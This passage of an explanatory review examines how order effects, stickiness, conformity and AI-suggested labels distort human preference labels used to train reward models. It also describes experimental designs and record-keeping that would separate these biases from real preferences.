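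Wu didn't ask raters to judge the swapped pairs again, so the experiment also can't show whether their preferences changed. Earlier studies that Wu cites found that false feedback about choices between faces influenced later choices. *The right face at the wrong place* lists several possible reasons, including dissonance, memory and a wish to repeat choices people believe they made. A rater could therefore stick to a choice they never made.

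If raters often lose track of which response they picked moments ago, memory alone is unlikely to make their labels very consistent. But displaying an earlier choice could strongly influence their labels, since raters rarely question what the screen shows. The detection rate may be higher in professional labeling, where raters can often see both responses throughout, than in Wu's experiment, where they saw only one response when they wrote their reasons.

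### Agreement when earlier choices are hidden

To measure stickiness, a developer first needs to know how often raters repeat a preference without being reminded of it. The three-day repeat test in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* gives a rough estimate. With their earlier choices hidden, raters favored the same side again in 34 of 46 pairs (73.9%) where their first preference was strong and 17 of 29 (58.6%) where it was slight.

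With so few pairs, the 95% confidence intervals are wide (about 60% to 84% for strong preferences and 41% to 75% for slight ones), so the difference between them could be due to chance. Some disagreements involved a rating of "about the same" rather than a reversal. The raters were also judging answers to questions they had once asked ChatGPT themselves, so their preferences may have been firmer than those of raters who judge answers to strangers' questions.

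These percentages are easier to interpret with a formula. If a rater picks the favored response with probability p each time, and the two judgments are independent, the chance that they agree is

p² + (1 - p)².

Ignoring ties and differences between pairs, 58.6% agreement corresponds to picking the favored response about 71% of the time, and 73.9% agreement to about 85%. Fairly clear preferences can therefore produce a lot of disagreement even when raters are careful.

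Suppose a developer shows raters their earlier choices, and they repeat 77% of their slight preferences. That could reflect firm opinions, stickiness or both. If a comparable group repeats only 59% with the earlier choices hidden, then showing the choices added 18 points of agreement. A k of 1 in the rater equation would produce that increase, but it would raise agreement on strong preferences by only 10 points, from 74% to 84%. Stickiness would therefore make slight preferences look almost as reliable as strong ones.

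Memory and strengthened preferences would still raise agreement in the group where the earlier choice was hidden, so the comparison measures only the effect of displaying the choice and probably understates total stickiness.

The delay before raters repeat their judgments must also be the same in both groups. Zylberberg and colleagues found that when people chose between the same snacks twice, their two choices matched less often the more trials came between them. If one group repeated its judgments after ten minutes with its earlier choices visible, and another after three days with them hidden, the difference between the groups would combine the effect of seeing earlier choices with the effect of time. Assigning raters at random to visible or hidden choices, with equal delays, would avoid this.

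### When raters get a chance to revise

Sticking to an answer is harmful when a rater has a good reason to change it. Shah and Zhou (2016), in *No Oops, You Won't Do It Again*, proposed a way to help crowdworkers fix careless mistakes. A worker answers a question, sees a reference answer that may be wrong, and can then change the original answer. The reference could come from other workers or a computer program.

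Workers might exploit this by guessing at first and then copying the reference. To discourage that, Shah and Zhou designed a payment rule based on a few hidden questions with known answers. According to the paper's ICML reviews, the rule rewards workers for switching only if their confidence in the other answer exceeds a threshold above 50%. If the threshold were 60%, a worker who had become 55% sure of the reference answer should still keep the original one. The rule deliberately adds a little stickiness to keep workers from drifting toward whatever answer they see.

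Shah and Zhou's evidence came from simulations, in which five workers with a chance to revise their answers produced better training data than nine without one. But as one reviewer pointed out, the simulations assumed that workers would make fewer errors on the second attempt, so they could not show whether real people correct themselves.

In *An Empirical Study on Short- and Long-Term Effects of Self-Correction*, Kobayashi, Morita and colleagues (2018) asked 196 workers to match photographs of birds to one of four similar species. After each answer, workers saw their choice again and could change it. Half of them also saw an answer from someone who had done well on the task. Accuracy improved for the workers who saw this other answer and stayed about the same for the rest.

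Stickiness could explain why a second look didn't help, since the workers could see their original answers. But a worker who can't tell the species apart has no reason to do better on a second attempt. Accuracy could also have stayed flat even if workers changed their answers, because corrections and new errors can cancel out. Hiding the original answers from some of the workers would have made the test cleaner.

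In another experiment, Kobayashi and colleagues asked 191 people to match paintings to four artists, then showed them either the correct answer or a random one. Accuracy rose with correct answers and didn't change with random ones. On average, about 25% of workers changed their answer at the revision stage, compared with about 10% in the bird task. Workers had identified only about 36% of the paintings correctly in an earlier test, so many wrong answers must have gone unchanged. Some of that persistence was reasonable, since nobody told the workers which reference answers to trust and half of them saw random ones.

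These results are hard to apply to AI responses because preferences have no correct answers to check against. If a rater switches from response A to B after learning of a factual error they missed in A, the new label is probably better, but if they switch after seeing that a colleague chose B, it may reflect conformity. Kobayashi and colleagues mention systems that show workers other people's reasons, which at least gives them something to evaluate besides a verdict.

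Developers can also limit how many labels a reference could influence. *Millionaire* (2018) proposes giving workers a hint only on questions where they feel unsure, so their confident answers remain independent. But unsure raters are probably the most easily swayed, so a developer who offers hints on preference labels would need to store the original label alongside the revised one.

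## Do raters conform to labels they can see?

Suppose a rater comparing two explanations of a tax rule slightly prefers response A, but the screen shows that three other raters chose B. The rater might switch because the others may have noticed a mistake in A, so their labels carry information. The rater might also switch because agreeing saves the trouble of looking up the rule, or avoids standing out if the employer tracks disagreements. In Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, some people gave an obviously wrong answer about the length of a line after hearing everyone else in the room give it, which is hard to explain by information alone.

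A rater who follows well-informed peers will be right more often, but one who agrees to avoid trouble will copy mistakes as readily as good judgments. Both motives raise m, the weight on visible peer labels in the rater equation, and the developer can't tell from a label which one was at work. Both also make the data less useful, because a copied label adds little information to the earlier ones.

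### How accurate raters can produce uninformative labels

Suppose A is the better response, and each rater working alone would pick it 70% of the time. Now suppose the raters judge one after another and see every earlier label. Each wants to be right, trusts the other raters' judgment as much as their own, and follows their own judgment when the evidence is tied.

The first rater sees no earlier labels and reports their own preference. If the second rater disagrees with the first, the evidence is tied, so the second rater also reports their own preference. But if the first two labels are both A, the third rater knows of two judgments for A and at most one, their own, for B, so they pick A whichever response they prefer. The fourth rater knows that the third label added no information, so they pick A too, as does everyone after them. Economists call this an information cascade.

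The first two raters both pick A 49% of the time and both pick B 9% of the time. In the remaining 42% of cases they split, and the next two raters are in the same position as the first two. The cascade therefore settles on A in 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09) = 84% of cases and on B in the other 16%.

A cascade makes late raters right 84% of the time instead of 70%, but it gives the developer a less accurate majority vote. A majority vote among 15 independent raters would be right 95% of the time. Among 15 raters in a cascade, it would be right only 84% of the time, about the same as among five independent raters, and adding another hundred raters to the cascade wouldn't improve it.

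The labels would also look far too certain. All 15 would match in 58% of cases, compared with about 0.5% if the raters worked independently. A reward model trained on 15 identical labels would learn a large gap in quality. Any correction for dependent raters has to allow for the possibility that 13 of those labels add no new information.

Real raters are unlikely to follow this logic exactly. If some of them ignore the visible labels, their choices keep adding new information, and a mistaken early lead may shrink. *Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* examines what happens to an inferior option's popularity after early choices favored it.

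### Experiments with random votes

A comment with many up-votes tends to attract more, but this may be because the comment is good. Taylor (2013) explains in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias* that separating the effects of quality and influence requires a randomized experiment. In *Social influence bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) ran one on an unnamed news site similar to Reddit, where users vote comments up or down.

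The experiment lasted five months and covered 101,281 comments. The researchers gave 4,049 new comments an automatic up-vote and 1,942 an automatic down-vote, and left the other 95,290 alone, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Science Shows How Reddit Users Are Like Sheep*. Users then cast 308,515 votes on these comments without knowing about the experiment.

An automatic up-vote made the next viewer 32% more likely to vote the comment up. This is a relative increase, so if 5 in 100 viewers would normally have done so, between 6 and 7 would do so after an automatic up-vote. Comments with an automatic up-vote also had final scores that were 25% higher on average. *Meta*, a forum post about voting systems, quotes the paper's finding that these comments received no more down-votes than the rest.

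MIT News' *How online ratings affect your judgment* reports that down-votes attracted further down-votes, but that up-votes from users who seemed to be correcting an unfair score outweighed them. Aral attributes this to people being more skeptical of negative opinions. In the same article, the sociologist Duncan Watts suggested that the site's users may simply have had a positive bias. The estimate for down-votes is also less precise, because fewer than half as many comments received a down-vote as received an up-vote.

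This asymmetry has no simple equivalent in preference labels, because a visible label that prefers A over B is favorable to A and unfavorable to B. Still, the correction of down-votes shows that people who see a verdict can be moved to disagree with it as well as to agree, so m could vary between raters and might even be negative for some.

Part of the effect also came from attention. Users of the site could ignore a comment, so an automatic vote might have attracted more voters without changing anyone's mind. Taylor reports that the automatic votes increased voting, but found little evidence that they drew in different kinds of people. The automatic votes also changed the share of up-votes within groups of users, which suggests that some opinions shifted. Raters who must label every pair can't abstain, so only the change in opinion matters for them, and the 25% figure can't be converted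 into a value of m.

The herding also varied by topic, appearing in politics, business, and culture and society, but not in economics, IT, general news or "fun." The economist Matthew Jackson wondered whether subjectivity or emotion explains the difference. Chance may explain some of it, since the 4,049 comments average fewer than 600 per topic.

Glenski and Weninger (2016), in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, tried the same idea on Reddit and got different results. Their program randomly gave each new post or comment an up-vote, a down-vote or no vote, after a delay of up to an hour. Four days later, they recorded each score and subtracted their own vote.

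| Experiment | Items | Effect of an up-vote on the final score | Effect of a down-vote on the final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muchnik and colleagues | 101,281 comments | +25% | Later up-votes offset it |
| Glenski and Weninger | 93,019 posts | +11% | -5% |
| Glenski and Weninger | 96,486 comments | No significant effect | -37% |

Glenski and Weninger think visibility explains most of the gain for posts. Reddit moves a post up the page when its score rises, so more people see it, and most votes on the site are up-votes. A post can gain points this way even if nobody cares what earlier voters thought. Reddit also displays only the top 200 comments by default, so a single down-vote may hide a comment in a long discussion.

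The earlier experiment is therefore better evidence of conformity. According to Glenski and Weninger, its site sorted comments by time instead of popularity, so an extra vote changed the score that users saw but not the comment's place on the page. The Reddit result for up-voted comments is also less clear than it looks in the table, because a few comments had very high scores, which makes averages unreliable, and some of the paper's other statistical tests did show an effect.

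Asking people whether they conform may not reveal whether they do. Glenski and Weninger mention a survey in which Reddit users said social influence had little effect on their votes.

### Paid raters who see earlier votes

Eickhoff (2018), in *Cognitive Biases in Crowdsourcing*, studied a task closer to preference labeling. Paid raters read a search topic and a document, then marked the document relevant or not relevant. Eickhoff measured their accuracy against earlier judgments of the same documents by experts at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. With no other information on the screen, raters matched the experts about 80% of the time.

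To test for a bandwagon effect, Eickhoff added a fake count to each answer button showing how many of ten earlier raters had chosen it. The higher the count for "relevant," the more often raters chose it too, whether or not the document was relevant. Counts of four to six had little effect. Unlike on the news site, negative votes also swayed raters, though somewhat less than positive ones.

Eickhoff then showed raters the true earlier votes, and accuracy fell from 80% to 76%. Eickhoff attributes the drop to later raters following early votes that were wrong. But copying alone shouldn't lower average accuracy. If earlier votes are right 80% of the time, a rater who copies one at random will also be right 80% of the time. The late raters in the cascade example did better than they would have alone.

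Something else probably contributed to the drop. Raters may have read less carefully once they could see a vote count, or the earliest raters may have been worse than average. Most raters may also have misjudged the same tricky documents, and the visible majority may then have swayed some raters who would have got them right.

In a larger comparison with 4,500 topic-document pairs, raters were 79% accurate with the standard interface and 69% accurate when they could see the true earlier votes. The loss ranged from 1 to 22 percentage points across nine sets of topics. The average loss of 10 points is surprisingly large, because Eickhoff collected only three labels per pair for each version of the interface, so raters probably saw two earlier votes at most.

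In the same paper, Eickhoff tests stickiness, calling it anchoring. Raters first had to guess a document's relevance from its age, its length and a meaningless random number. They then saw the title and text and could change their answer. The guesses were right 49% of the time and the final answers 67%, compared with 81% for raters who saw everything at once. Raters would get the same 67% if they kept their guess 44% of the time and otherwise made a fresh judgment with 81% accuracy.

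When Eickhoff showed the title and text first and the useless details second, accuracy did not fall. This suggests that the early guess, not the extra details, had lowered it. In the larger comparison, accuracy with an early guess was only 63%, so guessing early lowered accuracy more than seeing other people's votes did. The result shows that people can stick to an answer they had almost no reason to give, although few labeling systems ask for a verdict before showing the content.

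### Labels suggested by AI

Raters often review labels suggested by an AI system instead of starting from scratch. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (*Bias in the Loop*, 2025) studied this with 2,784 crowdworkers and ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a figure "according to the AI," and raters decided whether it was correct. The researchers had prepared these figures themselves, so they controlled which ones were wrong.

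They randomized three features of the task:

- Some raters had to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected a suggestion, while others only had to reject it.
- The first three suggestions were either all correct or all wrong.
- Half of the raters could earn a £0.75 bonus if their accuracy was in the top 10%.

The researchers measured performance on the other seven tables, four of which had a wrong suggestion. Raters left 18% of errors uncorrected when the suggestion contained a wrong digit, about 23% when it came from the wrong year or emissions category, and 69% when spotting the error required understanding the reporting rules.

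These percentages don't measure conformity directly, because every rater saw suggestions. Someone who didn't understand the rules might have chosen the same wrong figure without one. Only 21% of raters accepted a correct suggestion that took specialist knowledge to recognize as right, which supports this explanation. Most would have accepted it if they had simply deferred to the AI.

Raters who had to do the extra work of entering a correct figure rejected fewer suggestions, which is clearer evidence that people agree to save effort. They let more errors through but also rejected fewer correct figures. Their accuracy was 68%, against 66% for the others, but this advantage disappeared in an analysis that adjusted for raters' characteristics and time on the task.

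The bonus made no meaningful difference. Beck and colleagues suggest that it may have been too small, or that raters were already doing their best. Seeing three wrong suggestions at the start didn't make raters noticeably more suspicious later, either. Their attitudes toward AI mattered more. Raters who had expressed favorable views in a survey a week earlier let more errors through than skeptics did. However, the researchers couldn't assign attitudes at random, and fewer than half of the raters had taken the survey.

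A good suggestion can also make raters much more accurate. In *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media*, Beck, Lee and colleagues (2021) had 21 students classify tweets about pandemic restrictions. Students who worked alone matched expert labels 71% of the time, compared with 91% for those who saw suggestions from a fixed AI model. Agreement between students, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.48 without suggestions and 0.78 with them.

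But the suggestions on the test tweets were right 97% of the time, so a student who copied every one would have beaten the group's average. This accuracy was probably so high because the model had trained on those same tweets. On tweets held out from training, a model of this type was right only 68% of the time. The experiment therefore shows little about how students handle wrong suggestions, and the higher agreement may partly reflect seven people copying the same suggestions. However, the students accepted only about 73% of suggestions overall, and this rate did not rise with practice.

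An AI suggestion is only a partial substitute for a colleague's label. Both can carry information and make agreement easier, but disagreeing with a machine doesn't risk offending a coworker or looking foolish in front of one. People also have opinions about AI that may not apply to other raters. Five matching labels from colleagues look like five separate opinions even if four are copies, whereas one system's suggestions come from a single source. The emissions tables also had correct answers, while many preference labels depend on taste.

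None of these experiments showed peers' preference labels to people rating AI responses, so none measured m for that task. Their results make it likely that m would be above zero on average, at least when a rater is unsure or sees a clear majority.

### Preference data built from public votes

The same herding could affect the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, because Reddit users can see comments' scores. The dataset contains 385,000 pairs of comments, each pair answering the same question in one of 18 forums on subjects from cooking to legal advice. It is intended for training reward models, although people, not AI systems, wrote the comments. Each preference is inferred from the two scores (up-votes minus down-votes, plus one), usually without anyone having compared the comments directly.

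Comparing raw scores would favor comments that appeared early, because they have had more time to collect votes. The Stanford team therefore kept a pair only if the higher-scoring comment appeared no earlier than the other. Suppose comment B appears at 9:00 and gets 40 points, while comment A appears at noon and gets 50. A had three hours less to collect votes, so its lead can't come from extra time. If A had appeared first, the team would have discarded the pair.

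This rule doesn't remove herding. Suppose A and B are equally good and would each end up with 40 points, but A's first reader happens to vote it up. If that vote raised A's final score by 25%, the average effect on the news site, A would end up with 50. The dataset would record a preference for A, and the posting times would give no reason to doubt it.

The rule also accounts only for the exposure a comment gets from being posted early. Reddit sorts comments partly by their votes, so a comment with a few lucky votes can rise above an older one and get more readers. This would increase its score even if readers ignored the scores they saw.

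Stanford acknowledges in its description of the dataset that visible scores influence voters. It warns that the preferences may differ from those of people who vote independently, and that models trained on them may not work well where votes are independent. It recommends considering only pairs where one score is much higher, such as twice the other. This would exclude the example of 50 against 40, but herding can produce big gaps too. On the news site, an automatic up-vote made a comment 30% more likely to reach a very high score.

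Whether herding harms a reward model depends on who votes first. If early votes are random, they will favor a long answer on one question and a short answer on another, and much of the error will average out over thousands of pairs. But if early voters share a preference that most readers lack, herding will spread it to the final scores. For example, people who check new comments might prefer short, confident answers because they are quick to read. A reward model could then learn to favor brevity and confidence.

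A later version of Stanford's dataset adds answers from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites that also displays scores. *Quantifying the impact of cognitive biases in question answering systems* (Burghardt, Hogg and Lerman, 2018) studied this kind of voting in an experimental system. People strongly favored answers near the top of the list, and more so when an answer seemed popular or there were many to choose from. Together, these influences made people's choices of the best answer less dependent on the answers' actual quality. On a site that displays scores and sorts by them, the answers that seem popular would also be near the top.

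Herding may be weaker when voters can check quality for themselves. *Culling the herd* (2016) describes a randomized experiment with "likes" on a video-on-demand service and tentatively suggests that ratings are more robust when customers have outside information about a product. Someone who runs the code in a Stack Exchange answer has similar information, so votes on programming questions may be more trustworthy than votes on matters of opinion. But many voters probably don't run the code, and a dataset of final scores doesn't show who did.

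## How can these distortions be told apart from real opinions?

Suppose half of a company's raters choose the longer response 80% of the time, and the other half choose it 20% of the time. Every judgment is independent, so no choice affects a later one. Two successive choices by the same rater still match (both longer or both shorter) with probability

0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68.

Longer and shorter responses win equally often overall, so an analyst who expected two choices to match 50% of the time would conclude that raters repeat themselves. The pattern looks like assimilation if the two choices concern different pairs, and like stickiness if they concern the same pair. If the analyst coded choices as longer or shorter instead of left or right, and fitted the rater equation without allowing for differences between raters, the estimate of a or k would be 0.75, although the true value is 0.

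Collecting more labels of the same kind would only measure the 68% more precisely. Economists call this an identification problem. *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life* (Manski, 2006) explains that studies of identification work out what a researcher could conclude from a sample of unlimited size, and some questions remain open even then.

### Lasting differences and real influence

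The standard treatment of this problem comes from research on unemployment. People who have been out of work are more likely to be out of work again, and *Heterogeneity and State Dependence* (Heckman, 1981) gives two explanations. Unemployment may change people's prospects or preferences, which is called true state dependence. Or people may differ in lasting, unmeasured ways, so that past unemployment only identifies those who were always at higher risk, which is called spurious state dependence. A rater who repeats an answer because they gave it before shows true state dependence, while one who keeps choosing long responses because of a lasting taste for them shows spurious state dependence.

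Heckman illustrates the difference with urns. In this setting, each rater would draw from an urn in which red balls mean "longer" and black balls mean "shorter." If the urns hold different mixes and each ball is put back after it is drawn, raters repeat themselves because their tastes differ. Raters also repeat themselves if the urns start out identical but each draw adds another ball of the same color, because earlier choices then change later ones. Heckman also describes urns in which someone swaps a random handful of balls for new ones after each draw, regardless of the color drawn. Choices made close together then match more often than choices made further apart, even though no choice affects another. A mood that lasts an hour would have this effect on a rater.

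In one special case, even complete label histories can't separate taste from influence. Suppose each rater's choices between longer and shorter responses follow draws from an urn that starts with one red and one black ball, and each drawn ball is returned with another of the same color. The first two choices match with probability 2/3. They also match with probability 2/3 in a second group, where earlier choices don't affect later ones but raters' rates of choosing the longer response are spread evenly from 0% to 100%. Any longer sequence of choices also has the same probability in both groups. This case is extreme because an early draw from the urn affects all later draws equally. Anchoring to the last item should fade faster, which would make it detectable from the order of the labels.

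Heckman found that past work affected later work among married women past their childbearing years, but that estimates with poor controls for lasting differences between the women greatly overstated the effect. *Identification of Dynamic Panel Logit Models with Fixed Effects* (2021) reports that ignoring such differences made the effect of past employment look about twice as large. Nobody knows the equivalent figure for people who judge AI responses.

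### Comparing raters with themselves

In the opening example, the false effect disappears when the analyst compares each rater with their own base rate. A rater who favors long responses chooses the longer one 80% of the time, whatever they chose in the previous pair. *Approximate conditional inference for panel logit models allowing for state dependence* describes a model that measures state dependence by the log-odds ratio between successive choices, holding each person's own tendency fixed. When the analyst pools all the raters, the odds of a longer choice are 4.5 times as high after a longer choice as after a shorter one. For any single rater, the odds ratio is 1, so the log-odds ratio is 0.

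However, an analyst has to estimate each rater's base rate, and short histories create an error in the opposite direction. *Surprised by the Hot Hand Fallacy?* (Miller and Sanjurjo, 2018) demonstrates this with a fair coin. If the coin is flipped three times, six of the eight possible sequences contain a flip that comes right after a head. Averaged across those six sequences, the share of heads among such flips is 5/12 instead of 1/2. The bias generally shrinks in longer sequences but grows with longer streaks. In 100 flips, the expected share of heads after five heads in a row is only 35%. Miller and Sanjurjo found this error in a famous study of basketball players that had concluded the "hot hand" was a myth, and correcting it reversed the conclusion.

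Likewise, a developer who averaged the raters' individual repeat rates could find a gambler's fallacy that no rater has. Pooling the coin flips from all eight sequences gives exactly 1/2, but pooling labels from raters with different tastes brings back the false 68%.

The same problem explains why the rater's base rate has to be calculated without the current label. Suppose a rater chose the longer response in 8 of 10 pairs, in a random order. When the current choice is "longer," 7 of the other 9 choices were too, so the chance that the previous one was "longer" is 78%. When the current choice is "shorter," 8 of the other 9 were "longer," so the chance is 89%. An analyst who uses the overall 80% as the base rate in both cases will therefore see "shorter" follow "longer" suspiciously often.

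Chen and colleagues' method for studying judges and loan officers avoids this bias by calculating the rate from the person's other labels and including it in a regression across many people. If a person's choices don't affect one another, the previous label's coefficient is then zero on average. Subtracting this rate from the current label instead leaves the bias in place, because with ten labels it gives the same result as subtracting the average of all ten and multiplying by 10/9. The regression is better at detecting an effect than at measuring its size, because the other labels include later ones that the current label may have influenced.

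A rater's tendency may also drift, so one base rate may not fit their whole history. Perception researchers check for this by shuffling the data. In *Individual difference in serial dependence results from opposite influences of perceptual choices*, people judged the tilt of patterns over 30 blocks of trials. The researchers shuffled the trials within each block, which removed any influence of order but kept the block's overall bias. Any dependence that remains after this kind of shuffle must be an artifact.

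Real experiments contain artifacts of this kind. In *Laws of concatenated perception*, shuffled data still showed a pull of 0.64 degrees toward the previous response. The pull was 1.69 degrees when the next response was used as the predictor instead, even though people hadn't given that response yet. Testing with the next response can mislead, because if one response influences the next, the two will be correlated whichever is used as the predictor. *Serial dependence in perception across naturalistic generative adversarial network-generated mammogram* avoids this problem by using the next image instead. A developer could similarly check whether the quality of the next pair predicts the current label. If it does, something is wrong with the analysis or the randomization.

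### Why agreement among peers is ambiguous

Raters who work together may agree because they influence one another or because they have something else in common. Manski calls the difficulty of telling these apart the reflection problem, and compares it to watching a person and their mirror image move at the same moment. Someone who knew nothing about optics couldn't tell whether one was causing the other's movements or both were responding to something else, no matter how long they watched.

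Manski (1991), in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*, writes the problem as an equation. In simplified form, it is

person's behavior = β × (group's average behavior) + γ × (person's circumstances) + noise.

Suppose everyone on a team has the same guidelines, which favor short responses. With "circumstances" set to 1, the team's average lean toward short responses is γ / (1 - β). If that lean is 0.6, the guidelines could account for all of it (γ = 0.6, β = 0), or they could account for 0.3 and the raters could double it by influencing one another (γ = 0.3, β = 0.5). Both explanations fit the data perfectly, but hiding peer labels would halve the lean in the second case and leave it unchanged in the first.

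Manski also shows that a researcher who doesn't know whose behavior people respond to can't learn it from their behavior alone. For preference labels, a record of what appeared on each rater's screen would provide this information. The order of the labels also helps, because a rater can only copy earlier labels. But if three raters choose B and a fourth sees their labels and also chooses B, B may just be the better response. To estimate m, a developer needs to know what the fourth rater would have chosen without seeing the other labels.

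### Experiments that separate the causes

Random assignment provides that comparison because it is unrelated to a rater's taste or a response's quality. Each design in the table isolates a different part of the rater equation.

| Design | What to compare | What it identifies |
|---|---|---|
| A separate random item order for each rater | Labels on the same pair after different previous pairs | a |
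| Hidden repeats after a delay | The same rater's two labels on a pair | The quality gap as that rater sees it; with the sides swapped, also habit |
| Repeats with the earlier answer shown or hidden at random | Second labels with and without the reminder | The part of k caused by the reminder |
| Peer labels shown or hidden at random | Labels on the same pairs with and without peer labels | m |
| Several independent raters per pair | Different raters' labels on the same pair | The shared quality gap, r_A - r_B, separately from each rater's habit |

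Showing pairs in random order makes the previous pair random, but not the previous label, because a rater's habits affect both that label and the next one. The cleanest comparison therefore uses choices made just after a pair with an obvious winner, where chance decided whether the winner appeared on the left or the right. Suppose raters pick the obvious winner 90% of the time. If a is -0.28, the value from the event-order task, they will then choose the left response in an evenly matched pair 44% of the time after an obvious left winner and 56% of the time after an obvious right winner. Neither a taste for long answers nor a habit of clicking left could cause this gap. A developer would need about 600 independent choices to have an 80% chance of detecting it, and nearly 9,000 to have the same chance of detecting a gap of 3 points.

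This comparison measures the total influence of the previous pair, whether it comes from the label or from the text. *Using Machine Learning to Test Causal Hypotheses in Conjoint Analysis* (2022) describes a more general test for surveys in which people choose between randomly generated profiles. A computer redraws the random profiles many times, and the researcher checks whether the profiles people saw earlier are more closely related to their current choices than the redrawn ones are.

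Showing raters the same pair twice without telling them reveals how much of their labeling is noise. In *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments*, Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues repeated eight prominent studies based on such choices and found that much of the variation in people's answers was effectively random. In a talk on the same work, King (2024) recommends adding one question to a survey to measure how reliably people answer. One repeated pair per rater could measure the reliability of preference labels in the same way, because a developer with thousands of raters can average the results across them.

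A hidden repeat only works if raters have forgotten their first answer. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, eight people rated the overall similarity of pairs of AI responses from 1 to 5. Each of them saw three pairs again, with the sides reversed and at least 12 other items in between. All 24 repeat ratings were within one point of the original, and 16 were identical. Two different people's ratings of the same pair were within one point only 78% of the time. Lasting differences between people would produce this pattern, but so would people remembering their first answers, since at the study's average pace the repeat could come after as little as roughly ten minutes.

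Randomizing whether raters see their earlier answers measures the reminder's effect. In the earlier example, comparison with the raters who didn't see their answers narrows k to about 1. If every rater sees the same gap, the 77% agreement among raters who saw their earlier answers would, alone, fit any k from 0 (firm opinions explain all of the agreement) to about 1.2 (raters have no real preference and only repeat themselves). Manski recommends reporting such a range when the data can't support a single number.

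Neither group's labels are necessarily closer to the truth. Panel surveys, which question the same people year after year, have a similar problem. *Is that still the same?* (Jäckle and Eckman, 2016) explains that such surveys tend to overstate how much people's lives have changed, so interviewers often remind people of their previous answers. But people may then agree with an old answer that is wrong or out of date. Researchers can sometimes check a reported job against an employer's records, but they have no such record of which of two stories a rater prefers.

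Wu's choice-blindness method suggests a stronger test. A developer could flip a coin to decide whether to tell each rater that they had earlier chosen A or B, then ask them to judge the pair again. Because the displayed answer is random, it is unrelated to the rater's taste, so any shift toward it would be an effect of the display. This involves deceiving raters, and the developer would have to exclude the resulting labels from the training data.

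If earlier raters disagreed about a pair, the developer can show a peer label without deceiving anyone by picking one of their real labels at random. In the earlier example with an m of 1, a visible vote for B cut A's chance of being chosen from 60% to 35%, and a vote for A would raise it to 80%. These shifts are equal and opposite on the logit scale. If the real shifts were unequal on that scale, a single m could not describe both.

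All these comparisons are easier if several raters judge each pair without seeing one another's labels. Their combined answers estimate how much better raters generally find one response than the other, and a rater who departs from that estimate in the same direction on many pairs probably has a personal taste or habit. Using several raters can't reveal an influence they all share, so it works best when each rater also gets a separate random order.

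### What developers need to record

These designs depend on records that a developer can't reconstruct later. For each label, the developer should store:

- a code that identifies the rater without revealing their name
- when the pair appeared and when the rater answered
- the pair's position in the rater's sequence, including items that never became training data
- everything on the screen, including which response was on which side and any earlier answers, peer labels or AI suggestions
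- every revision, with the original label and whatever the rater saw before changing it

The log should also record every random assignment, including those where the rater saw nothing extra. Otherwise, an analyst can't distinguish a rater who was assigned to see no peer labels from one whose page failed to load them.

Developers should check before collection starts that their labeling software exports fields such as choice order and response time, because it may not. *What Catches the Eye?* (2026) studied preferences between infographics, and each person made about 12 choices. It recommends comparing the first six choices with the last six and checking whether a preference for one side grows over time. But the researchers couldn't confirm that their survey platform's export included the order of the choices or the response times.

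Many public preference datasets contain only a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response. If longer responses win half the time in such a dataset, researchers can't tell whether half of the raters prefer long responses and half prefer short ones, or whether every rater is indifferent to length. Heckman credits Bates and Neyman, two statisticians who studied accidents in 1951, with showing that researchers need individual histories to separate lasting differences between people from the effects of past events.

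The labels "chosen" and "rejected" also don't record which response was on the left, so an analyst can't use the file to detect position bias or a tendency to alternate sides. If a rater changed an answer after seeing a colleague's, the file contains only the final choice. Even if the rows are still in their original order, an analyst can't tell where one rater's work ends and another's begins. No statistical model can recover a, k or m from such a file without assumptions that largely determine the result. The developer may still have the original logs, so outside researchers should ask for them before attempting a correction.

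### A proposed audit for raters under strain

Working conditions can also change a rater's judgment. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that raters under sustained stress come to prefer responses that comfort the user first and give advice later, if at all. No particular earlier label causes this shift, so it is neither anchoring nor stickiness. It resembles Heckman's urns whose contents change regardless of the draw. But if the strain lasted for hours, neighboring labels would become more alike, and an analyst could mistake this for assimilation.

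Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk make five predictions, but only one directly concerns raters' choices. They predict that a rater's preference for comforting responses should grow as the rater sees more distressing material. Testing this requires rater-level data that companies keep private. Even with that data, researchers would have to separate the effect of exposure from changes in the kind of task. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk consider their hypothesis weaker if preferences stay stable over time after controlling for the prompt's topic, the AI model's version and the rating guidelines.

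Their audit looks for traces in finished AI systems instead. It uses 200 prompts, split equally among traumatic events, loneliness, neutral questions and borderline safety cases such as a user who mentions suicide. Each system answers every prompt at least five times. Software then measures features such as how early the response comforts the user and the ratio of comforting sentences to sentences that redirect the user toward advice or help. If the hypothesis is right, these features should stand out in emotional conversations and stay near normal in answers to neutral questions.

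The audit is a proposal and doesn't show that strain has changed any preference label. The planned pilot would compare three training stages of Tülu 3, an open AI model. It can't test whether human strain affected the preference training stage, because OpenAI's GPT-4o, not human raters, judged the new comparisons for that stage. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present the pilot as a test of their measurements and acknowledge that a positive result could have other causes, such as a company's decision to make its system warmer.

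They suggest testing whether distressing conversations make raters prefer comforting responses by comparing raters' choices under neutral and stressful conditions, with an ethics review because the material could harm participants. Raters would again have to be assigned at random, because those who volunteered for distressing conversations might have preferred comforting responses from the start.

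## How can order effects be removed from a series of ratings?

Suppose a rater gives one AI response a 9 out of 10 and the next one a 5. If earlier data show that raters score half a point too low right after a 9, a developer could change the 5 to 5.5. This is a simple latent-variable correction. The developer fits a model of how a rater's impression becomes a rating, then uses it to estimate the impression behind each rating.

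The size of the error is hard to estimate because nobody can observe an impression directly. The cognitive scientist Michael Mozer and his collaborators published two solutions. One uses items with known true values, and the other uses items that the same person rates several times. Nobody appears to have tried either on ratings of AI responses.

### Learning the correction from known values

In *Improving Human Judgments by Decontaminating Sequential Dependencies* (2010), Mozer, Pashler and colleagues had people rate the gap between two dots. They set the size of each gap, so they could measure the error in each rating. They ran two experiments with 76 participants each and removed three kinds of error in turn.

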